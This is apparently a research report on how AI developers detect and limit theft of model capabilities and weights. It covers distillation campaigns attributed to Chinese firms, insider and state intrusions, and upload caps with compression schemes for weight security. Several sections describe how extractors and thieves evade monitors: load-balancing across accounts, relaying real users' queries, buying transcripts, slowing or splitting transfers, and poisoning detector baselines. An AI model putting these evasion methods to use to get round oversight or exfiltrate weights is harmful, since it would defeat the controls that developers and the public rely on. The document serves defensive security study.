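| DeepSeek against OpenAI's models | Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees | Unknown |

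The OpenAI entry comes from a Reuters story in The News. A Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

Volume was part of the evidence, but volume per account was not the main evidence in any of these cases. Anthropic wrote in February that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts all differed from normal use. It also compared network addresses and, in some cases, had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

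The DeepSeek campaign in February made up only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported that month. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was balancing the load across its accounts, partly for speed and reliability and partly to avoid detection. This probably kept each account's activity down, but it also synchronized the accounts. A monitor that compares accounts can detect that kind of coordination, as in Khilar's timing experiments.

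Moonshot used several types of account in its earlier campaign, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it through metadata that pointed to senior employees. Such evidence exists only when someone is careless, and an adversary patient enough to go slowly may also be more careful with metadata. Shared infrastructure is harder to avoid, because anyone running thousands of accounts has to pay for them and route their traffic through some network.

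### Relay campaigns and bought transcripts

Relay campaigns give a query monitor the fewest signs of distillation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude. The users believed Claude's answers came from Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users who reached its models through certain programming tools.

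The requests in a relay campaign come from real people writing about their own work in their own words, so neither the content nor the volume of a single account's requests has to look unusual. This is close to the kind of campaign that Khilar argued no query monitor can reliably catch.

Anthropic does not say how it found the relay. It describes the accounts as part of a proxy network, so the links between them were probably more useful for detection than the queries. Some of the content was odd for accounts that seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic says is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a person in Chengdu. An engineer's requests exposed live login credentials from several large Chinese companies.

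The operator of a live relay has to forward each request while the customer waits, so it cannot slow the campaign down and can only spread the requests over more accounts. It also learns only from the questions its customers ask. Xiaomi's alleged method avoids the time constraint, because the company saved conversations with its own models and replayed them through Claude later. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its models for free partly to attract developers whose sessions it could replay, since most of the replays began as the free period was ending.

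An AI company can also get Claude's answers without sending any queries itself. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people who used Claude through intermediaries. It also alleges that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the service exists to collect exchanges.

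In such cases the company that trains the student model may never appear in the developer's logs. Ordinary users send the queries at whatever pace they choose, and the intermediary sells the transcripts elsewhere, where a rate-based detector cannot detect the sale. The developer's best chance is to find the intermediary, for instance by discovering that it resells access without permission.

### What happened after the bans

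According to Anthropic, Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning one pool can therefore affect several campaigns, but any one company's requests may make up only part of an account's activity.

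The campaign continued after the culprit was identified. By 10 June, Anthropic knew enough to report Alibaba to the Senate. Anthropic later counted 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even at 3 million a day, the 41 days from 1 May to 10 June would account for only 123 million, so at least 28 million exchanges came after the letter to the Senate.

The September total also includes at least 122 million exchanges that Anthropic had not counted in June. Either the campaign sped up a great deal or the June count missed much of it. The second possibility would mean that Anthropic underestimated a very large campaign even after finding it.

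The agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. Bans have also had only brief effects on other kinds of misuse. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

If the developer only bans the accounts a detector flags, the detector may therefore gain little time, especially if it flags fewer than half of the colluders, as Khilar's monitors often did.

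### Campaigns that nobody reports

The public record contains only campaigns that a provider detected, attributed to someone and chose to disclose. Most were large and hurried. Alibaba's averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day for three months, and MiniMax needed less than a day to redirect traffic to a new model. Campaigns like these are the easiest to find. A campaign small and slow enough to look like normal use would be missing from the record, so the record cannot show what share of campaigns providers catch. It also does not show how common distillation is in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes.

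The two September lists differ, which hints that each is incomplete. Five companies appear on both. Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, while the agencies add StepFun, which they accuse of distilling several Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. StepFun appears in neither of Anthropic's two reports. Anthropic may have missed that campaign, or known about it and not disclosed it.

The agencies and the companies share information, so the same campaigns tend to end up on both lists, and the ones that nobody noticed end up on neither. Because the lists aren't independent, statisticians can't use the overlap to estimate how many campaigns are missing from both, and a large overlap doesn't suggest that few are.

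A company may also be absent from the reported campaigns because it did not distill rival models. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance. Outsiders usually have no such explanation for a company's absence and cannot tell whether it refrained from distilling or avoided detection.

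Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A smaller campaign could therefore still be worth running, although the extractor would have to accept the delay while the copied model ages. Providers seem able to find huge campaigns eventually, but by the time they stop one, the extractor may already have what it needs.

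Some reported campaigns, such as Moonshot's relay, were less conspicuous. Their discovery shows that extractors can be caught even when they keep the rate per account low, but it does not indicate how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

### How the providers respond

Most of Anthropic's defences do not depend on how fast an account sends requests. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one at a time. This lets it combine weak evidence from many accounts, including payment and network data, which Khilar assumed for the tests had revealed nothing useful.

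Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are if it sees signs of resale or of access from unsupported countries, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it said it had tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had used most. However, proxy services also use login credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and a check when an account opens does not stop someone who later takes it over.

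Classifiers check the content of requests for signs of extraction. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Content can reveal an extractor who works slowly if the queries differ from those of honest customers, but relayed queries may not differ.

Less informative answers protect the model even if every detector fails. Claude now gives users a summary of its internal reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. Google also has defences that can make a student model, one trained on its models' outputs, perform worse. When such measures apply to all customers, the developer does not have to identify the attackers, but honest customers also lose any benefit of fuller answers.

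The agencies recommend a more selective version, in which AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise against telling the suspects, who would then work around the change, but want safety researchers and outside evaluators to know. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to find out.

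How serious this is depends on how many of the flagged accounts are guilty. In the earlier example with 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts, more than 95% of flagged customers were innocent. The agencies also report that some distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the distillers may be the most likely to notice the change.

The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use an unusual amount for their subscription, new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. All three are signs of haste. They should work against the pools of premium accounts described in the advisory, which spread out requests to stay under usage limits (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). An extractor who keeps each account's use modest from the start would show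 none of these signs.

The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. Distillers spread their work across these companies, so each one may observe only a small part of a campaign. Combining their observations makes more of the campaign's volume visible without anyone having to lower a detection threshold. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies do not say who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

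### Evidence that the responses work

Google reports that its systems recognised the campaign of 100,000 prompts in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It does not say how much the attacker had collected by then. Anthropic says it rejected the vast majority of one company's attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning, but a few succeeded, and that company built a larger campaign on those. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the AI companies' layered monitoring for misuse in general had "mixed success" and that they must weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

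Changes in the adversaries' behaviour are better evidence, because a company does not abandon a good source of data without a reason. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there weaker. Fable's safeguards limit what the model will answer, so they would hinder a slow extractor as much as a fast one.

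The same thing seems to have happened on a larger scale. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's newest models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to distil. If so, the defences helped those two companies but may not have reduced the total amount of distillation.

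According to the summary of that report in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, with query patterns that closely matched distillation, and began to ban suspicious accounts. In this case, a change in volume across the whole service helped reveal extraction because many companies arrived at about the same time. A gradual move to Gemini would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary growth.

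## How slow intrusions and insider thefts were discovered

A thief inside the developer's network can copy files without sending the queries that extraction requires. Little public evidence exists about thefts of model weights. The closest comparisons are ordinary computer intrusions and thefts by employees, some of which went on for years before anyone noticed.

### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding was a Google engineer who worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, reported that the files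 ran to more than 14,000 pages and that prosecutors said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

Google logged employees' activity on its network, including transfers to online storage services, and used a data loss prevention system to monitor certain transfers in and out. Automated tools and human analysts compared building-badge records with login locations and alerted the security team if an employee seemed to be in two places at once. Google also restricted the most sensitive files to people who needed them for their work, including Ding.

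None of this exposed the uploads while they were happening. Ding uploaded copies he had made instead of the original files, which helped him evade immediate detection, according to the Department of Justice.

Google did notice a later upload, in early December 2023, when Ding put 66 files into a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Fuller closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

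Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Investigators then searched the activity logs and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last. Many of the file names matched Google's internal code names for its most advanced chips.

The number of files does not explain why Google noticed Ding's upload in December 2023 and not the earlier ones. He uploaded 129 files on the first day of copying, about twice as many as in December 2023, and the total was nearly 600 by the third month. A monitor that kept a running total for each employee would have recorded this, but whether the total would have stood out depends on how much honest employees upload. Ding had taken notes on his work laptop since he started the job, including a summary of a self-help book,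 and his lawyers argued that the copied material was personal notes. If many employees keep copies of such notes, most alarms about large uploads will be false.

The December alarm caught a real theft, but the investigation that followed was too narrow. The 66 files were only about a twentieth of what Ding had already taken, and Google's logs held evidence of the rest. Closing the case also left Ding able to download the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. He did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the interview. When a patient adversary finally sets off an alarm, the transfer that triggered it is likely to be a small part of the theft, so investigators have to look much further back.

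After the tip, Google also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China, so one of the records that the location check relied on was false. Fuller had suspected during the video call that Ding was not in the office, because the room was dark and Ding looked dishevelled.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The government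 is appealing the ruling on the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Intruders who stay for months or years

Volt Typhoon is US agencies' name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to a joint advisory with allied governments, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (ASD's ACSC). The group studies each target in advance and adapts its methods to it. It logs in through valid accounts and uses programs already on the victim's machines, so its activity looks like ordinary administration. An intruder who mainly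 wants to keep access also has little reason to move much data, so a monitor that counts outgoing bytes has almost nothing to detect.

Another set of long intrusions involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. They lasted 393 days on average, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The intruders put the program on network devices that cannot run the security software used on ordinary computers. These devices also have very little storage, so investigators find few traces on them (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The intruders probably lasted so long mainly because nobody monitored these devices, and they may not have needed to work slowly.

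Mandiant also investigated many cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. Like Ding, they have legitimate access from their first day. Half of these cases went undiscovered for more than 122 days.

| Case | Time before discovery | What the thief or intruder reached | Monitoring | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads, 2022–23 | 19 months from the first upload | Over 14,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Transfer logs, data loss prevention, location checks | A tip, then a search of the logs |
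| Ding's upload, December 2023 | Six days at most | 66 files | The same | Google's security team noticed the upload |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years in some networks | Networks of US critical infrastructure | Differed between victims | US agencies found signs of the group |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions | 393 days on average | Network devices and the systems that run virtual machines | Often none on the devices themselves | Differed between victims |
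| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) | Whatever the job gave access to | Differed between employers | Differed between employers |

Long intrusions also outlast the logs that investigators need. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard time for keeping logs, which would cover less than a quarter of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Once the early logs are gone, investigators cannot tell how the intruder got in or what left the network in those months. Google's logs on Ding went back at least 19 months. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, the search on 29 December would have reached back only to the end of September, about five months after the last of the earlier uploads.

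A CUSUM can raise an alarm without old logs, but its score does not show which transfers contributed to it. Investigators need the logs to work out whether a theft took place, and the slower the theft, the further back the logs have to go.

### How quickly victims find out, and from whom

Mandiant calls the time between an intruder's entry and discovery the dwell time. Across all its investigations in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Part of the overall rise may come from a change in the mix of cases rather than slower discovery of any one kind of intrusion. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

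Mandiant also records who first noticed each intrusion:

| Who first noticed | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, who told the victim | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware gangs announce their intrusions to get paid, but a thief who wants to use a model in secret has no reason to do so. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims discovered about 60% of intrusions themselves in 2025, and outsiders discovered the other 40%. Victims' own monitoring has improved since 2024, when the split was even, but outsiders still find many intrusions that victims miss.

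### What a median of discovered intrusions leaves out

Median dwell time covers only discovered intrusions. Suppose victims eventually discover 60 out of 100 intrusions, 30 of those within 14 days. The reported median is 14 days, but victims found only 30% of all the intrusions that quickly. If victims discovered fewer than half of all intrusions, the reported median could still be 14 days, even though most intruders would never be found.

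Growth in the number of intrusions also makes the figure look better. If the number of new intrusions doubles every year, an intrusion discovered in 2025 after two years dates from 2023, when there were only a quarter as many new intrusions. The 2025 statistics therefore contain relatively few slow cases and many fast ones. Intrusions that began in 2025 and take two years to discover will appear in the 2027 statistics, among a much larger number of new ones.

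Better detection can even raise the median, because victims may start to find old intrusions that they would once have missed, and these have very long dwell times. Kutscher thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defences. But victims also found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025, so better detection could explain some of the rise.

Ding's case shows how wrong a recorded detection time can be. Without the tip from Beijing, Google would have recorded that an employee uploaded 66 documents and was caught within six days. Any statistic based on such records would have included the case as a quick detection, although Ding had been taking files for a year and a half.

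Dwell time also doesn't show when the data left. An intruder who stays for 122 days may have copied everything in the first week, or spent most of that time looking for the right machine. A developer who wants to know whether a slow transfer would be noticed would learn more from the length of the transfer itself, which Mandiant's summary figures do not separate from the rest of the intrusion.

### Transfers kept below the alarm

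The 2017 MITRE ATT&CK entry on small transfers listed 21 examples as of September 2026: five groups, two campaigns and fourteen programs. They include APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, and the ransomware gang Play. The technique is common among criminals as well as spies, so a developer should expect even a fairly ordinary intruder to know about volume alerts.

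The list is weaker evidence of patience than its length suggests, because the entry cites evasion of detection as the reason in only a few cases. In others, the thieves split files because their channel carried only small pieces or because a service had a size limit. Splitting a file defeats a monitor that judges each transfer separately, but it doesn't change the total counted by a monitor that adds up a machine's outgoing bytes over a day or a month.

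Limiting the speed of a transfer is closer to what a patient adversary does, because it also lowers the daily total. Two of the entry's examples involve this, including a program with a speed setting meant to evade detection. Slow theft is therefore an established practice too, though the entry contains far less evidence of it than of splitting.

To detect data being sent out in small pieces, MITRE recommends looking for regular patterns, such as connections that send pieces of similar size at constant intervals, especially from programs that do not normally use the network. This method does not depend on the amount of data, so it can catch a slow automated transfer. However, one of the transfer programs MITRE lists already varies the size of its pieces, so developers cannot count on thieves' transfers being regular.

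### How far these cases apply to model weights

Intruders and insiders usually take emails, documents or source code, which are small. Ding took 14,000 pages, which would total 14 GB even at a generous megabyte per page. In the earlier example of a network that sends out 1,000 GB a day with a standard deviation of 100 GB, taking all of it in one day would have raised that day's volume by only a seventh of a standard deviation. A count of the company's total outgoing bytes could not have caught Ding, however quickly the files were copied. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights has to move hundreds of times as much data.

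The undetected year at Google is therefore poor evidence that someone could take weights unnoticed in the same way, but much better evidence about training methods and other small secrets, some of which people can memorize. The Wire China quotes messages from the trial in which the chairman of the Chinese start-up that had recruited Ding asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not knowledge once a person had left the job.

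The long stays matter more directly for the theft of weights, because a slow transfer succeeds only if the intruder keeps access until it finishes. The overall median stay was 14 days, but spies and insiders are the intruders most likely to want a frontier model, and even among their intrusions that victims discovered, half had lasted more than four months. A developer therefore cannot rely on removing an intruder before a slow transfer finishes.

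Tips from outside are less likely to help. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had been more blatant than the thieves in other cases, because he advertised Google's technology to investors. A government that ran a stolen model only on its own computers would give outsiders very little to notice. The developer would depend almost entirely on its own monitoring and on limits that hold even if nobody notices the theft.

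## Upload limits that make stealing the weights slow

An upload limit on the machines that hold a model's weights slows theft even if nobody notices it, and unlike an anomaly detector, it needs no estimate of normal traffic. If a data centre's only connection can send out 10 GB a day, an intruder who fully controls every machine inside still cannot send out more than that.

Calibration poisoning does not work against a fixed cap, because the developer sets the cap instead of learning it from past traffic. A developer who raises the cap whenever traffic grows loses part of this advantage, because stolen data then counts towards the growth.

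A cap is also easy to check. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, estimates that the software needs fewer than 200 lines of code and says that a wire's limited capacity can also enforce the cap. A security team can be much more confident in a device this simple than in the operating systems and processors behind it.

### The least time a theft can take

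If the weights have size $S$, the cap lets out $C$ per day and an intruder can use a share $f$ of that capacity, the theft takes at least

$$T_{\min} = \frac{S}{f\,C}$$

days. Rinberg's example is a 1 TB model whose developer sends its customers about 1 TB of text a day. The cap cannot be lower than the customers' traffic, so an intruder who took over the entire connection would need one day. With a tenth of the connection, the theft would take ten days.

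An intruder could hardly use the entire connection for long because, as one reader of Rinberg's post objected, someone would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. But the cap has to be higher than average traffic to allow for peaks, and a thief can use the spare capacity without any customer losing an answer. If the average is 1 TB a day and the cap is 1.5 TB, a thief who used all the spare capacity would finish in two days. This would raise the daily total by half, which even a simple rate-based detector should notice. A thief who wants to avoid the detector has to take much less each day, so the cap and the detector work better together than either does alone.

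Rinberg suggests a "token bucket" (unrelated to language-model tokens), which allows for peaks without raising the long-run cap. An allowance builds up at a rate $r$ per day to a maximum of $b$, and each byte sent is subtracted from it. At most $b + rt$ can leave over $t$ days, so stealing data of size $S$ takes at least $(S-b)/r$ days.

A developer can also cap the total data sent out over the model's whole life, instead of the daily amount. If the cap is smaller than the weights, nobody can steal a full copy through that connection, no matter how patient they are. This is possible only if the model's answers to customers fit under the cap.

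### Greenblatt's proposal

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that they might fit. Greenblatt thinks others had invented upload limits many times before, but most later work on them starts from this post. The argument relies on the weights being far larger than most other secrets worth stealing.

Greenblatt expected an AI company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer, because a company that spent far more on running the model than on training it would probably do better to train a more capable one. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are findings about how to use computing power efficiently in training, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

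That could still be far more tokens than the model has parameters. However, most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which come in from customers and never need to leave. Much of what the model writes can stay inside too, including its reasoning and discarded drafts. Employees who use the model heavily could work on computers next to the data centre, behind a second upload limit. The developer can then compress whatever has to leave.

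Greenblatt applied the idea to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break the data centre's physical security. He estimated a chance of about 60% that serious work on compression and limits would be a useful defence even if it couldn't guarantee that. These are one researcher's guesses, and he says he is not a security expert. They also depend on usage and model-size figures that only the companies know.

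### Compressing what customers receive

Greenblatt's compression scheme uses two models. The strong one, whose weights need protection, runs in an inner data centre. A weaker one, whose theft would matter less, runs both there and in an outer data centre that communicates with customers. For each token of an answer, both data centres use the weak model to compute the token's probability. A method called arithmetic coding then encodes likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in more. A token with probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits and one with a probability of 1 in 8 takes 3.

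If $P$ is the distribution of the strong model's text and $Q$ the weak model's prediction, the average cost is

$$H(P) + D(P\|Q)$$

where $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and $D$ is the KL divergence, here measured in bits. The developer can reduce the second term by training the weak model to imitate the strong one. In an early experiment for the 2024 post, Fabien Roger trained small open models this way and got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

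Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured the compression on a large set of real chatbot conversations. An ordinary open model compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights each trained on one subject, reduced this to 9%, or about one and a half bits per token. That is roughly 15 times as many bits per token as in Greenblatt's GPT-6 example.

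The text can be compressed further if the customer does not need the exact words. The team asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible. On the mathematics problems, the compressed size fell from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original, and to 3.4% when the team chose the most compressible of ten rewrites. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But a program can check the answers to these problems, and shortening could do more harm when a customer wants a careful explanation.

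The most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the strong model's replies leave the data centre. The questions don't have to be sent in, because a copy of the small model inside can generate the same ones. Ten bits is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

With this help, Claude Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but stronger Claude models had solved, depending on the benchmark. Haiku could have made much of this improvement without the strong model. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% of those it had previously failed by answering its own ten questions, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On a set of competition problems, it solved 11% by itself and 7% with Opus. Opus was also given the correct solution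 when it answered, which it would not have in normal use. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production.

For the 1 TB model with 1 TB of daily text, Rinberg estimates how long a thief with the whole connection would need if the developer lowered the cap to match the compressed traffic:

| What leaves the data centre | Share of original size | Least time for the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 100% | 1 day |
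| Text compressed with an ordinary open model | 18% | 5 days |
| Text compressed with adapters for each subject | 9% | 10 days |
| Brief rewrites, then compressed | 3–4% | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days, if it worked for every request |

The methods in the first three rows already work in the laboratory, but they would be difficult to run for millions of customers. Both data centres have to compute exactly the same probabilities, and small numerical differences between machines can garble everything after the first error. Intruders can also compress the weights, which shortens the delay that a cap imposes.

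### Whether the proposal survives the growth in use

Greenblatt's assumption about the amount of text now looks about right. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that the model passed 100 trillion tokens, including prompts, through Google's interface for developers less than three weeks after its launch on 18 November. If a tenth of the tokens were output, the share that one of Rinberg's readers thought plausible for Google, Neon writes about 0.6 trillion tokens a day. At a constant pace, it would write over 100 trillion in half a year. Greenblatt's second estimate for GPT-6, extrapolated from OpenAI's traffic, was 200 trillion tokens in the same length of time.

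The models, however, are much smaller than he assumed. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", far below the 100 TB of the GPT-6 example. If Neon's weights are also a few terabytes, its output would be several times their size, since 100 trillion tokens at one and a half bits each is about 20 TB. A lifetime upload limit smaller than the weights would then cut off paying customers within a couple of months, and Neon's use in Google's own apps would make that happen sooner.

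This is a harder test than Greenblatt intended, because the proposal was about a company's best model and Neon is a mid-tier one, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*. A company's largest model probably has more weights and fewer users. The limit on total uploads could also work for a model that the company uses only internally.

In a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers had moved towards smaller models. He thought this shift was less of a problem than it seemed, because newer models do much of their work in reasoning that customers never receive.

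For daily caps, growth is the bigger problem. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's developer API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. At that rate, traffic doubles about every six months. If an AI developer raises its cap at the same pace, the time needed to steal a model of a given size also halves about every six months. New data centres can absorb some of the growth, because each can have its own cap, but an intruder who gets into several can combine their caps.

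### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg distinguishes three kinds of theft by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives people time to act. A slow one takes so long, perhaps two years, that the weights are no longer worth having by the time it ends.

Detection is almost useless against a thief who can copy the whole model in one operation, because the alarm sounds after the copy has been made. A large model runs on thousands of servers, so a thief can copy it quickly even if each server leaks only a small part. The upload cap therefore has to apply to all the servers together. In Rinberg's scheme, the cap is meant to turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Monitoring and incident response then have to stop the intruder, or force them to go so slowly that the theft is no longer worthwhile.

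Only the last method in the table above, which does not yet work reliably, gives defenders more than 122 days, Mandiant's median time for discovering espionage. If the thief can use only a tenth of the connection, compression with adapters would stretch the theft to 100 days, which is still too short. This comparison is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because spies in the middle of a large transfer may be easier to find than those who merely keep their access. But a cap that gives defenders ten days will not protect a company that takes four months to notice intruders.

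How long a theft can take and still be worth completing depends on the thief. The weights lose value quickly for a competitor. At the eight-month halving rate mentioned earlier, a competitor could train an equally good model after two years with an eighth of the computing power. A government that cannot buy enough chips to train its own models might still want the weights after two years. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon loses even less by waiting, because the model will contain the same information in two years as it does today.

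Developers can also make slow theft less rewarding. If the company retires a model and removes it from its servers before the transfer is complete, the thief has only part of the weights and probably cannot run them. Developers could also rearrange the weights regularly, as Greenblatt suggests. A model's neurons can be reordered quickly without changing its answers, but pieces copied before and after a rearrangement don't fit together unless the thief restores the original order. Doing that on the developer's own machines may be hard to hide, and doing it elsewhere requires sending out considerably more data. Rearrangement greatly hinders slow thieves but doesn't affect those who finish copying before the next one.

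### What developers have adopted

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, it introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes these "egress bandwidth controls" as preliminary. Security software can also block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, so the system is partly a cap and partly a rate-based detector. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not that low in 2025.

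The accompanying technical report calls the limits experimental and says they may prepare Anthropic to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. The company found that setting the limits had already helped it detect and respond to intrusions, because staff had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

As of February 2026, Anthropic said the controls make large thefts slower and easier to detect, but it did not claim they make theft impossible, and it gave no figures for the limits. Its ASL-3 protections also do not cover government hackers with advanced methods or insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. These adversaries are the most likely to have the patience for a slow theft.

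The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, proposes a stricter design. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in the 2024 RAND report, which Rinberg and colleagues also cite as a source for the idea of limiting uploads. A company at this level should be able to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the group's requirements, describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

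Their design puts every system with direct access to the weights into a "weight enclave" inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and the draft requires the limit to work "even if attempts go undetected". The company is supposed to choose the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Since the attackers in the draft have years, the limit would have to be very low, or the company would have to replace the model before they could finish copying the weights.

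Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that companies where this isn't true need other controls. They have in mind a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which should meet the condition more easily than a popular commercial service. To reduce traffic further, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers and summarising results inside the enclave.

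The limit would also make it harder to train one model across several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may connect enclaves directly, so a company would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices. According to the draft, such training might become infeasible, and this is one of its main open questions.

### What a cap misses

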